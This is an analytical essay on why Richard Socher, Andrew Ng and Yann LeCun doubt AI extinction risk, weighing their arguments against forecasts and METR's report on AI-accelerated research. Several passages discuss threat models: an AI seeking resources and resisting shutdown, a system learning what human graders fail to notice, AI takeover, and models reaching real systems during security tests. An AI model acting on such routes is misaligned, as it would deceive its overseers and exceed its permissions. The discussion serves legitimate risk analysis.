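# Richard Socher, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun on AI risk

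## The three researchers and how they came to be grouped together

Richard Socher, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who helped build deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data and underlies nearly all of today's AI. All three reject the claim that AI is likely to wipe out humanity. They also favor open models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. LeCun won the Turing Award for his part in deep learning, and Ng has probably taught it to more people than anyone else. Socher, the youngest, brought neural networks into the study of language and now heads Recursive, a company trying to build AI that improves itself.

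All three reject the claim that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse. Proponents of the claim argue that AI will come to far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks (superintelligence), perhaps quickly, because AI systems will design their own successors. They expect its goals to differ from those its makers intended, and expect it to be able to overcome human resistance. The physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of superintelligent systems in 2014, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of experts in signing a Statement on AI Risk, which included the phrase "risk of extinction". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has repeatedly put the probability of extinction at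 10 to 20%, according to Bojić (2025), in *Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI*. By September 2026 Tom's Hardware had run a headline about an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate of more than 10% within ten years.

Few of these people say extinction is more likely than not. Someone who accepts Hinton's figure thinks humanity will probably survive, but can still be very worried. The three do not share that worry. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Ng has called talk of extinction overblown, and Socher argues that having several superintelligences would push the risk toward zero.

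### Three careers

LeCun has worked on AI the longest of the three. In the 1980s he proposed that researchers could design artificial neural networks to imitate the human brain, an idea that many people mocked for decades, according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He spent roughly 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist while also a professor at New York University, and left Meta in late 2025. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup with $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). AMI works on "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict what an action will do to it. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun made the move because he thinks large language models (LLMs) are a dead end.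 LLMs are the networks behind today's chatbots, and they learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

Meta's current AI chief, Alexandr Wang, sees things very differently. In November 2026 he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", that is, AI designing better AI with little human help. Giella (2026) reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Wang also called it lazy thinking to treat superintelligence as inevitable.

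Ng is a Stanford professor who co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and later became chief scientist of the AI group at the Chinese search company Baidu. He also co-founded two online teaching companies, Coursera and DeepLearning.AI. Socher recalls in an interview with Potts and Yu (2022), *Podcast episode: Richard Socher*, that Ng's interest in neural networks still puzzled his colleagues when Socher arrived at Stanford in 2009. He remembers Daphne Koller, another Stanford professor, asking why Ng had picked a niche that was always promising and never quite delivered, when he could have worked on so many things.

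Socher was born in Dresden in 1983 and studied linguistics and computer science in Germany before going to Stanford. In 2009 he was on the team, led by Fei-Fei Li, that built ImageNet, a database of hand-labeled pictures that grew to more than 20,000 categories. Researchers used it to train and compare image-recognition systems. In 2014 he finished his doctorate and, with two co-authors, released GloVe, a method that gives every word a vector (a list of numbers) so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The same year he founded MetaMind, an AI company. Salesforce bought it in 2016, and he became Salesforce's chief scientist. He left in 2020 to start You.com, which began as a search engine for the public. Its users mistook the AI summaries at the top for advertisements and scrolled past them. The company now sells search results for use by other companies' language models.

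He also came close to the discovery behind those models. For several years, he told Potts and Yu, his group had the most accurate language models by the standard measure, which is how much probability a model gives to the word that comes next. He suggested to a colleague, Stephen Merity, that they make one much larger and see what it could generate. Merity thought this was mostly engineering, and Socher did not press the point. OpenAI then released GPT-2, which by Socher's account was the same idea at a far greater size. Another of his papers described one model trained on ten language tasks, each posed as a question about a text. Reviewers rejected it, but OpenAI's researchers cited it in their early GPT papers. Socher's doubts about doom therefore come from someone who worked in the line of research that now alarms people.

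### What Socher took from Ng

Ng has the strongest personal tie to Socher, through Stanford. The university's catalogue entry for Socher's doctoral thesis, *Recursive deep learning for natural language processing and computer vision* (2014), lists Christopher Manning as primary advisor and Ng and Percy Liang as thesis advisors. A notice from Princeton University (2014) for a talk that spring described Socher as a student "working with Chris Manning and Andrew Ng". Socher, Manning and Ng had by then been publishing together for some years.

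Socher has explained more than once that his approach to language came from Ng's side of the department. Language researchers at the time relied on features, properties of words and phrases that a programmer chose by hand and fed into a statistical model. Socher noticed that his fellow students gave 80 or 90% of a paper to the model but spent almost 80% of their working time on the features. In computer vision, a small group around Ng was dropping hand-chosen features. They gave a neural network raw pixels, and it learned to pick out edges, then corners, then combinations as complex as an eye. Socher wanted neural networks to learn features from language in the same way.

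There was an obstacle, which is that those networks took tiny images of a fixed size, while sentences come in any length. His solution was the recursive neural network, which Socher, Manning and Ng (2010), in *Learning Continuous Phrase Representations and Syntactic Parsing with Recursive Neural Networks*, applied to parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Every word starts as a vector. The network takes two neighbors, *a* and *b*, and computes a vector for the phrase they form:

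*p* = *f*(*W*[*a*; *b*])

Here [*a*; *b*] is the two vectors laid end to end, *W* is a table of learned weights and *f* is a simple nonlinear function. Because *p* has the same length as *a* and *b*, the network can merge it with the next phrase using the same *W*, and repeat this up the tree until a single vector represents the whole sentence. "Recursive" here means that the function takes its own output as input, and has nothing to do with AI improving itself. Socher thought for about two weeks that he had invented this, then found that researchers in the 1980s had tried it on grammars of about ten words. Language conferences kept rejecting his papers, and until 2014 he could persuade almost no other doctoral students to join him.

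All this shows an intellectual link between Socher and Ng, but not that Socher took his views on risk from Ng, and there is some reason to doubt that he did. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023) reports that Ng also taught machine learning to Sam Altman. Altman went on to run OpenAI and signed the extinction statement. In a 2026 interview with Thought Economics, Socher credited Ng and others with the idea of learned features, but on catastrophe he gave his own arguments and attributed his readiness to make them to "a slight contrarian in me".

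There is no known comparable tie between Socher and LeCun, but they and Ng all backed neural networks when respected colleagues thought it a mistake. Their willingness to defy expert opinion, having seen it be wrong before, doesn't explain much about their disbelief in doom, because Hinton and Bengio also worked on neural networks through the years of neglect and reached the opposite conclusion about AI risk.

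### Who groups them, and under what name

Ng and LeCun have been linked in debates about AI risk since at least 2015. That year, a critic of the press coverage complained that journalists kept quoting the same few unworried researchers, and named Ng and LeCun. In December, both sat on a panel at a symposium on the social effects of machine learning, held during the field's main conference. One topic was whether to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Wars* (2015) lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the AI critic Gary Marcus among the other panelists. In 2023, Ng and LeCun recorded a conversation opposing a proposed pause in AI development. According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng opened it by saying that they had been friends for a long time.

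Socher entered the debate separately from Ng and LeCun. Lashinsky (2017), in *Why At Least One AI Expert Isn't Worried About AI taking Over*, profiled him for *Fortune* when he was 34 and chief scientist at Salesforce. Ng and LeCun had long been saying much the same thing, but Lashinsky mentioned neither of them. He contrasted Socher with Elon Musk and the investor Masayoshi Son, and divided the debate into "humanists" and "Terminators", with Socher among the humanists. Socher's own words were more careful. He said there was "no credible research path, currently," toward self-conscious algorithms that set their own goals, which limited his claim to the state of research in 2017. Three months later, Socher (2018) went further in his own article, *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Is Distracting Us From the Real Task*, and called the doomsday scenarios "compelling fictions".

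Journalists and scholars tend to group each man with different people. Fast Company Middle East's *These 7 experts say our fears about AI are overblown* includes LeCun but neither of the others. Most of the other experts it lists, such as the linguists Emily Bender and Noam Chomsky, doubt that the technology is intelligent at all, a view not shared by LeCun, who has spent his life building it. Bojić compares LeCun with his fellow prizewinners, using two long interviews with each. He found 28 passages on existential and long-term risk in Hinton's interviews and five in LeCun's, none of which endorsed the risk of extinction. Ng appears in a 2023 VentureBeat article on researchers who objected to the extinction statement. Most of them complained that the statement drew attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation, whereas Ng argued that AI would be a key part of the solution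 to existential risks. In 2026 R&D World paired him with Fei-Fei Li, Socher's old ImageNet colleague, as two pioneers who worried more about extreme rhetoric.

No article, list or critic in English or German seems to name all three together. Grouping Socher with Ng and LeCun therefore depends on how closely his arguments resemble theirs, which has to be checked one argument at a time.

The usual labels don't help much with this because they concern different questions. A "skeptic" withholds belief, but the belief could be that superhuman AI is near or that it would kill everyone. LeCun doubts both, though according to Bojić he accepts that machines will eventually be smarter than people. Socher dismissed both in 2017, but he can now doubt only the second, since his business plan depends on the first. Ng is a skeptic about the second in the most ordinary sense of the word. In a letter to his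 readers, *Existential risk I don't get it*, he wrote that he felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", partly out of regard for some of the people who believe in the risk, and he asked whom he should talk to.

"Optimist" is a stronger label, because an optimist expects things to go well, and refuting one route to disaster isn't enough to justify that. Socher gladly accepts the label. He calls his philosophy "constructive optimism", by which he means that technology offers the best solution to most problems, and that people who are able to work on such a solution should do so. Bojić applies "technological optimism" to LeCun, which is fair as long as it means optimism about AI in the long run. LeCun is one of the gloomier people in the field about the AI that most of the industry is now building.

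An "accelerationist" wants AI development to go faster, without government interference. The term fits LeCun badly, because he has little reason to speed up work he considers a dead end. It fits Ng only partly, because his objection to laws that would crack down on open models is more about who may build AI than how fast they build it. Socher's work brings him closest to the term, but in 2018 he wanted "the right oversight from scientists and political leaders", and in 2026 he told Thought Economics that waves of automation can be painful and even turn violent, and that people need social systems to help them through.

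## How near superhuman AI is, and whether fear of it is a distraction

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng made his best-known remark about AI risk in February 2015, while he was at Baidu. A reporter had asked him about Musk's and Hawking's warnings about AI. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he replied that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that hundreds of years from now people may have colonized Mars and be dying of pollution there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know.

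Ng's remark claims both that the danger is remote and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. Neither claim implies the other. Engineers who design stores for nuclear waste plan for leaks thousands of years away, and a danger can be close without anyone knowing what to do about it. Ng, though, based the second claim on the first, saying that evil AI was "just so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". He would therefore lose support for both claims if the danger turned out to be closer.

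The standard reply is that learning to control a superhuman system may take longer than the warning before it arrives. Suppose researchers need 30 years for that work and will get ten years' clear warning. If they wait for the warning, they start 20 years late, whether the system was 50 or 500 years away when they decided to wait. Mars is a poor comparison here because a planet's population grows slowly and is easy to count. AI may give no such gradual signal, particularly if AI systems start to speed up their own development. Ng could still answer that early work is wasted when nobody knows what the eventual system will look like. That was a reasonable worry in 2015, though not everyone in the field put off early work because of it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had made an AI ethics board a condition of Google's purchase of the company.

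When a reporter asked Ng whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, he gave no direct answer, but he cited machine translation as evidence that human-level AI was far off. English-Chinese systems had by then processed nearly every parallel text in the two languages, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that humans must learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas".

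### What LeCun thinks is missing

LeCun also thinks today's systems lack something, but while Ng described people as learning from very little data, LeCun stresses how much a small child takes in. He gave the figures in an interview that 杨 (2026) reported on November 30 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word), at about three bytes each, which is nearly all the text publicly available online. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second.

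- Model: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 60 to 90 terabytes
- Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds both to about 100 terabytes, and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The two totals are about equal, so LeCun's argument has to rest on the kind of information the child receives rather than the amount. He thinks text captures only a narrow, abstract part of what people know, and that a system trained on it has no solid intuitions about physics, causes or space. He made much the same case in Seoul on October 12, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, he said, but nobody has built a car that drives itself under all conditions, or a robot that can do a task without any training for it. He argued that LLMs do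 well at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most of the real world is much harder to predict. World models, his alternative, would have to learn physical laws and causal relations.

One objection comes from Socher himself, who told Thought Economics that intelligence is like a volume in a space with many dimensions, such as language, vision, movement and social coordination, and that none of them is logically necessary. A blind person can still be intelligent. LeCun could reply that blind people learn about the world through touch and movement, so the example weakens his argument about the optic nerve more than his argument for physical experience.

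LLMs no longer learn only by predicting existing text. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes the method behind many of the recent gains in coding and math. Developers have a model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, then train it to write more of the kind of text that led to correct answers. Limits on what a model can learn from the internet may therefore not apply to what it can learn by trial and error.

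Even if LeCun is right about LLMs, his argument is about which kind of AI will reach human level and doesn't settle when that will happen. AMI Labs is trying to build what he says LLMs lack. If it succeeds, his doubts about LLMs will be no reason to think AMI's systems are safe. LeCun also grants that LLMs are good at coding and mathematics, which make up a large part of AI research. So even if LLMs can't reach human level themselves, they could help people invent whatever replaces them, perhaps quite soon.

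### Socher's essay of 2018

Socher's reason for calm in 2018 was closer to Ng's. In his *Fortune* essay that January, he wrote that no credible research supported the doomsday scenarios, and that they "distract us from addressing the immediate threats posed by AI". He meant biased training data and a workforce drawn from too narrow a group. An AI judge in a beauty contest had preferred light-skinned contestants, a Google algorithm had labeled black faces as gorillas, and a résumé-screening system had favored European-American names. He wanted developers to be open about where their data came from, and he imagined a new job, the "AI Monitor", for people who would check a system's inputs and outputs. On the workforce, he cited figures showing that Black, Latin, American Indian and Native Pacific Islander students made up only 17% of computer science majors.

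Ng had made almost the same argument three years earlier. Both men were responding to Musk and reasoned from the research of the day. Ng saw no "realistic path" from the software he worked on to evil AI, and Socher saw no credible research pointing to catastrophe. Each then named a nearer problem. Ng's was jobs, which he thought machines might take over much faster than industrialization had displaced farm workers. The main difference is that Ng gave a date, while Socher said only that AI was "still in its early days", so the essay doesn't commit him to thinking that superintelligence is far off now.

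The distraction argument is weaker than it looks, because calling a fear a distraction assumes that the fear is unfounded or premature. If superhuman AI were ten years away and likely to kill people, biased hiring software would be just as bad as it is now, but few would call the larger danger a distraction. The argument also relies on the claim that worry about extinction leaves less attention for other harms, but neither Ng nor Socher gave evidence for this. It may well be true of newspapers, but lawmakers seem able to handle both. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) points out that a single paragraph of the European Union's AI Act lists disinformation and accidents in critical sectors alongside loss of control over AI.

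### Socher's change of course

Socher later treated superintelligence as something to aim for. In a short post on constructive optimism, he recommends working toward grand goals even when they are not yet possible, and his first example is artificial superintelligence. "We may not get to it very soon," he wrote, but trying to build it would likely bring incredible progress anyway. The post is undated and appears on the same page of his website as his *AI Safety Paradox*. It is probably from 2024 or later, because what looks like an older post on that page discusses the price of GPT-4o.

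He then started a company to build it. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Startup Recursive Superintelligence Secures $650M* dates the founding to 2025 and names Tim Rocktäschel, Jeff Clune, Josh Tobin and Tim Shi among the founding team. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026) would put it in January 2026. The company announced its plans on May 13, 2026. According to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026), it had raised over $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, in a round led by Google's venture arm, GV, and the investment firm Greycroft. The AI chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also took part. Recursive had fewer than 30 employees and no product.

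The idea behind the company goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could therefore design still better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Recursive wants to build AI that is good at improving AI, without waiting for a machine that is better at everything, and then apply the same approach to other sciences. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* quotes the company's announcement calling this the "fastest path to superintelligence".

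Socher presents Recursive's work as a continuation of what he has always done. He told Thought Economics that once neural networks learned their own features, researchers spent their time designing the networks by hand, which he calls "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the usual method for training a network. His response was a single model for ten language tasks. But people still write the prompts and think of the ideas for each new model, and Recursive wants AI to take over most of this too. He called this the "next — and maybe last — level" needed to get to superintelligence. In July 2026, when Amazon announced a $410 million cloud computing deal with Recursive, he said that its automated research system could already "outperform years of human optimization" and that the advantage would compound.

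His book, *The Eureka Machine* (2026), came out that September. It is mainly about science, and according to the publisher, Socher argues that AI will bring a century's worth of breakthroughs in the next decade. He also predicts a superintelligence that keeps improving itself until it reaches "various theoretical upper bounds". So he expects the improvement to level off, but far above human ability. His ten-year forecast is for the scientific breakthroughs, not for superintelligence.

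None of this strictly contradicts the 2018 essay, which was about the research of its day, but Socher can no longer use the argument he shared with Ng. His case against doom now depends on a separate claim, that superintelligence would help defenders more than attackers. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, his co-founder Clune takes the dangers "extremely seriously".

### Forecasts and evidence in late 2026

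Ng still thinks AGI is decades away. He told Fast Company so in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, and by AGI he meant AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can, including learning to drive. He has tried to make this demanding definition testable. In *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), from his newsletter The Batch, he proposed a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge would give an AI work that its developers had not seen in advance. He thinks ordinary benchmarks are too narrow and developers end up tuning their models to them.

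AGI and evil AI are different, but "decades" is still much nearer than the centuries in the Mars comparison. It also fits awkwardly with another of Ng's estimates. According to Constantin, he told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the odds of AI causing human extinction were about one in 10 million over a century. If AGI is decades away, much of that century comes after it arrives, so the estimate must rest mostly on a belief that AGI would be safe, which the Mars comparison does not support.

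LeCun has been more willing to say what AI still lacks than to predict the year it will become superhuman. Neither he nor Ng seems to have said much in 2026 about AI speeding up its own development, which has changed other people's forecasts the most. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the forecasts revised in November, including new timelines from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, a claim he calls wild in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

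Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, by a little. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Although 18 months of good predictions don't establish when AGI will come, they make it harder to treat a forecast of decades as the cautious one.

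The November revisions were largely a response to one report. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that since October 2025 scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On those figures, AI was adding roughly 0.7 of the old pace (80% of the extra 0.9), and without it Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old pace.

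All of these numbers are uncertain. The speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the broadest conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In an intelligence explosion, AI would speed up research, the better models that resulted would speed it up again, and their successors would speed it up further. A single doubling would make progress faster, but the pace would then stay constant. METR couldn't show that repeated gains will happen, but according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

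The best reason to doubt that it will is that research involves more than solving problems with checkable answers. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers by human scientists, who then graded the agents' attempts. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses and responding to feedback, and they carried on with approaches that had plainly failed. This fits LeCun's view that such systems are strong on predictable sequences and weak elsewhere. It is also a problem for Socher, since beating "years of human optimization" sounds like work with checkable answers. But an AI that is bad at choosing hypotheses can still greatly speed up the work of people who are good at it, and people still do much of the choosing. According to Scribner's *What "RSI" means* (2026), Anthropic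 said in September that AI led about 26% of its research and development work and collaborated on 90%.

Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research, but it can be hard to tell when such a threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had extensive access to confidential data, and published that judgment almost four months later.

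## Whether a superintelligence would or could wipe out humanity

Rapid progress toward superintelligence threatens human survival only if the resulting system would try to kill people or let someone else do it. LeCun, Ng and Socher all doubt either will happen, for different reasons.

### Motive

In his 2023 conversation with Ng, LeCun said that humans evolved a wish to dominate because they are a social species, and that solitary animals lack it because they have no need for it. He argued that an AI system would have no such wish unless its designers gave it one. They could instead give it objectives that keep it submissive, and he thought it very unlikely that people smart enough to build a superintelligence would fail at this.

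Developers of today's LLMs can't write a goal directly into them. They reward the outputs they like and hope the model has learned the goal they intended. LeCun counted controllability among AI's real problems, but expected later systems, built on new ideas, to be much easier to control. His argument is therefore partly a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet, and it offers little reassurance if LLMs reach superintelligence first.

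An AI also doesn't need an urge to dominate to be dangerous. Whatever its goal, it will usually do better with more money and computers, and it will fail if someone switches it off. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. A desire for power isn't needed to explain this, since a model working on a hacking exercise may just take whatever route is open.

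Socher told Thought Economics that it is "totally unclear why more intelligence leads to more wanting to kill everyone". He thinks a superintelligence would know that it needs people to maintain its servers. He also objects to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole world into them. Socher sees the story as an odd mixture of superintelligence and "super stupidity", because a system able to wipe out humanity would surely realize that there is no point in making paperclips nobody wants to buy.

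He is right that intelligence doesn't make an AI want to kill people, but it doesn't make it want to please them either. The AI in the story understands the market for paperclips, but its goal is to have more of them. It could predict how horrified its makers would be and not care, just as a con artist can understand what his victims want and still cheat them. If training rewards whatever looks good to human graders, a system can learn both what they want and what they will fail to notice. An AI that needs people to keep its servers running has a reason to keep them alive only until robots can do the work. Training may not go wrong, but if it does, greater intelligence won't fix the problem by itself.

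Ng has questioned how AI would cause extinction more than whether it would have a motive. In his June 2023 letter *Existential Risk?*, he wrote of keeping an open mind but said he struggled "to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk for our extinction". He then talked to people who disagreed, and reported back that fall in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. Some feared that a bad actor would use AI to make a bioweapon, and others that AI would wipe people out inadvertently, as humans have done to other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He said he couldn't disprove them, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to come and destroy humanity.

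In December he told a US Senate forum that he saw no "plausible path" to extinction. To his credit, he then tried to write one down. Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, gave three steps and a probability for each over the next 100 years:

- A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, perhaps because someone asked it to cut carbon emissions: less than 0.1%.
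- Other leading AI systems fail to notice it or stop it: less than 1%.
- It gains the means, such as nuclear weapons or the skill to manipulate people into using them: less than 1%.

Multiplying these gives Ng's figure of one in 10 million. He called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, and the answer depends almost entirely on the inputs. The 1% for the second step is hard to defend, because companies train their systems in similar ways on similar data, so whatever corrupts one may well corrupt the others. Using 10%, 50% and 10% instead gives one in 200. Those numbers are no better supported than Ng's, but the method doesn't rule them out. Ng chose the 0.1% partly because today's systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm, but as with the paperclips, a system can know this without acting on it.

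Another participant drew the opposite conclusion. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of this.)

Even if all three men are right about a superintelligence's motives, some humans want to kill everyone. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger is the power a superintelligence confers, whoever ends up using it, and that people who find a rogue AI implausible often wrongly dismiss the whole risk. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse, and police found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people. Nielsen imagines such a cult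 asking a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola.

### Socher's AI Safety Paradox

Socher takes this scenario more seriously than the paperclip scenario, and calls a biological attack the best argument against his view. He replies that if AI could design a perfect supervirus, he would have it design a super vaccine, and that the people who want to prevent such an attack have far more resources than those who want to carry it out.

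Socher turns this into a general argument in his short essay *AI Safety Paradox*. Attackers have traditionally had the advantage because they need to succeed only once, while defenders must stop every attempt. Many people expect cheap intelligence to make this worse, but Socher thinks it will do the reverse:

1. A system, such as a computer network or the human body, has a large but finite number of attack vectors, *N_d*. An attack vector is one particular way of breaking in or doing harm.
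2. Finding and closing one vector costs *c*, which is mostly the cost of intelligence.
3. Defenders with a budget *B_d* can therefore close *N* = *B_d* / *c* vectors.
4. As intelligence gets cheaper, *c* falls and *N* rises until it reaches *N_d*. No way in is then left.

Defenders can close every way in once the cost *c* falls to *B_d* / *N_d*, which is above zero. The attackers' budget doesn't affect this condition, because they can't get in at any price once every way in is closed. Socher can therefore grant that an attack costs less than a defense and still expect defenders to win.

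To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a system has 40,000 attack vectors, defenders have $10 billion, and an attacker has $10 million. Suppose also that each attempt costs the attacker the same amount, *c*, and that the attacker picks vectors at random without knowing which are closed.

| Cost per vector | Vectors closed | Coverage | Attacker's tries | Chance that at least one works |
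|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10,000 | 25% | 10 | almost 100% |
| $500,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 20 | almost 100% |
| $278,000 | 36,000 | 90% | 36 | 98% |
| $253,000 | 39,600 | 99% | about 40 | 33% |
| $250,000 | 40,000 | 100% | 40 | 0% |

Defenders get almost no benefit until they have closed nearly all the vectors. At 99% coverage, the attacker still has about a one in three chance of getting through. A bank might survive those odds, but they would be terrible if the attack were a virus that could kill everyone. If coverage stays at 99%, cheaper intelligence helps the attacker. At $25,000 a try, the attacker can afford 400 tries and has a 98% chance of getting through at least once. Socher's conclusion therefore depends on whether defenders can find and close the last few vectors.

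Socher acknowledges that the argument fails if attackers can cut their costs massively and defenders can't, or if there are infinitely many attack vectors. He assumes that defenders usually have the larger budget, and adds that giving both sides the same open models would help defenders. Ng similarly told the Senate forum that if flaws are easier to find, "the advantage lies with the defender". He also made an exception for unequal capabilities, as when a nation state uses advanced AI against a regional bank. Socher's *B_d* hides this problem, because the world may spend far more on defense than on attack while the bank has only its own budget.

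### Can defenders find every attack?

Socher thinks networks and human bodies both have a finite number of attack vectors. He writes that the theoretical maximum number of viruses is in the millions, but that only about 40,000 are viable because of limits on their structure, how they bind to cells, and their evolutionary stability. His source is an analysis by an AI agent from You.com, his company.

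Socher's number looks much too small. The virus that causes COVID-19 has a genome of about 30,000 letters, so changing a single letter gives about 90,000 variants, and changing two gives about four billion. Most would be harmless or barely different, and one vaccine can work against many variants. Socher could therefore say he is counting families of viruses, but then someone has to work out how many families there are. Evolutionary stability is also a poor filter for weapons, since an engineered virus would need to last only long enough to do its damage.

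A finite number isn't enough if defenders don't know what is on the list. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out the conditions for attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that make a chatbot misbehave. Suppose that there are *N* possible attacks, that each round of testing has at least a probability *ε* of finding any given one that is still open, and that every repair works and lasts. The chance that any attack is still open after *t* rounds is then at most

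*N*(1 − *ε*)^*t*

With 40,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, about 1,520 rounds bring the chance of a remaining gap below 1%. This supports Socher's case, because the number of rounds grows only slowly with the number of attacks. But *ε* has to be above zero for every attack, including kinds that nobody has thought to test for. If the list of attacks is infinite, defenders can eventually block any particular one, but at any given time others will still be unblocked.

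The list also changes, at least for software, because programmers keep writing new code with new flaws. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this as a queue in which defenders find flaws and patch them in order, while each open flaw attracts a growing number of attackers. In its main model, the average number of successful attacks per flaw stays finite only if defenders both discover flaws and get through the patching queue faster than the number of attackers grows.

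Speeding up both sides equally may not keep defenders ahead. The crowd of attackers grows at the rate its members recruit new ones minus the rate at which they leave. Suppose these rates are 3 and 2, so the crowd grows at a rate of 1, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 1.5. If AI doubles both recruitment and discovery but attackers leave at the same rate as before, the crowd grows at a rate of 4 and defenders fall behind, because they discover flaws at a rate of only 3.

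### From a design to a working defense

Socher's *c* includes everything needed to close an attack vector, yet he expects it to fall with the price of intelligence. This may be roughly true of writing a software patch, but it isn't true of a vaccine, which also takes trials, factories and people to give the injections. In the example above, full coverage requires a cost of $250,000 per virus, or about three thousandths of a cent for each of eight billion people. If making and delivering each defense cost $1 million, coverage would stay at 25% even if intelligence were free.

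Attackers face physical obstacles too. Ng told the Senate forum that the lab work needed for a bioweapon would remain very difficult, and that most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to agree. He also suggested there would be an early warning, since well-funded drug companies would probably be using AI to make many new cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist group could use it to make a dangerous organism. This supports Socher's argument, but the terrorists would need to make and release only one organism, while the cure would have to reach almost everyone.

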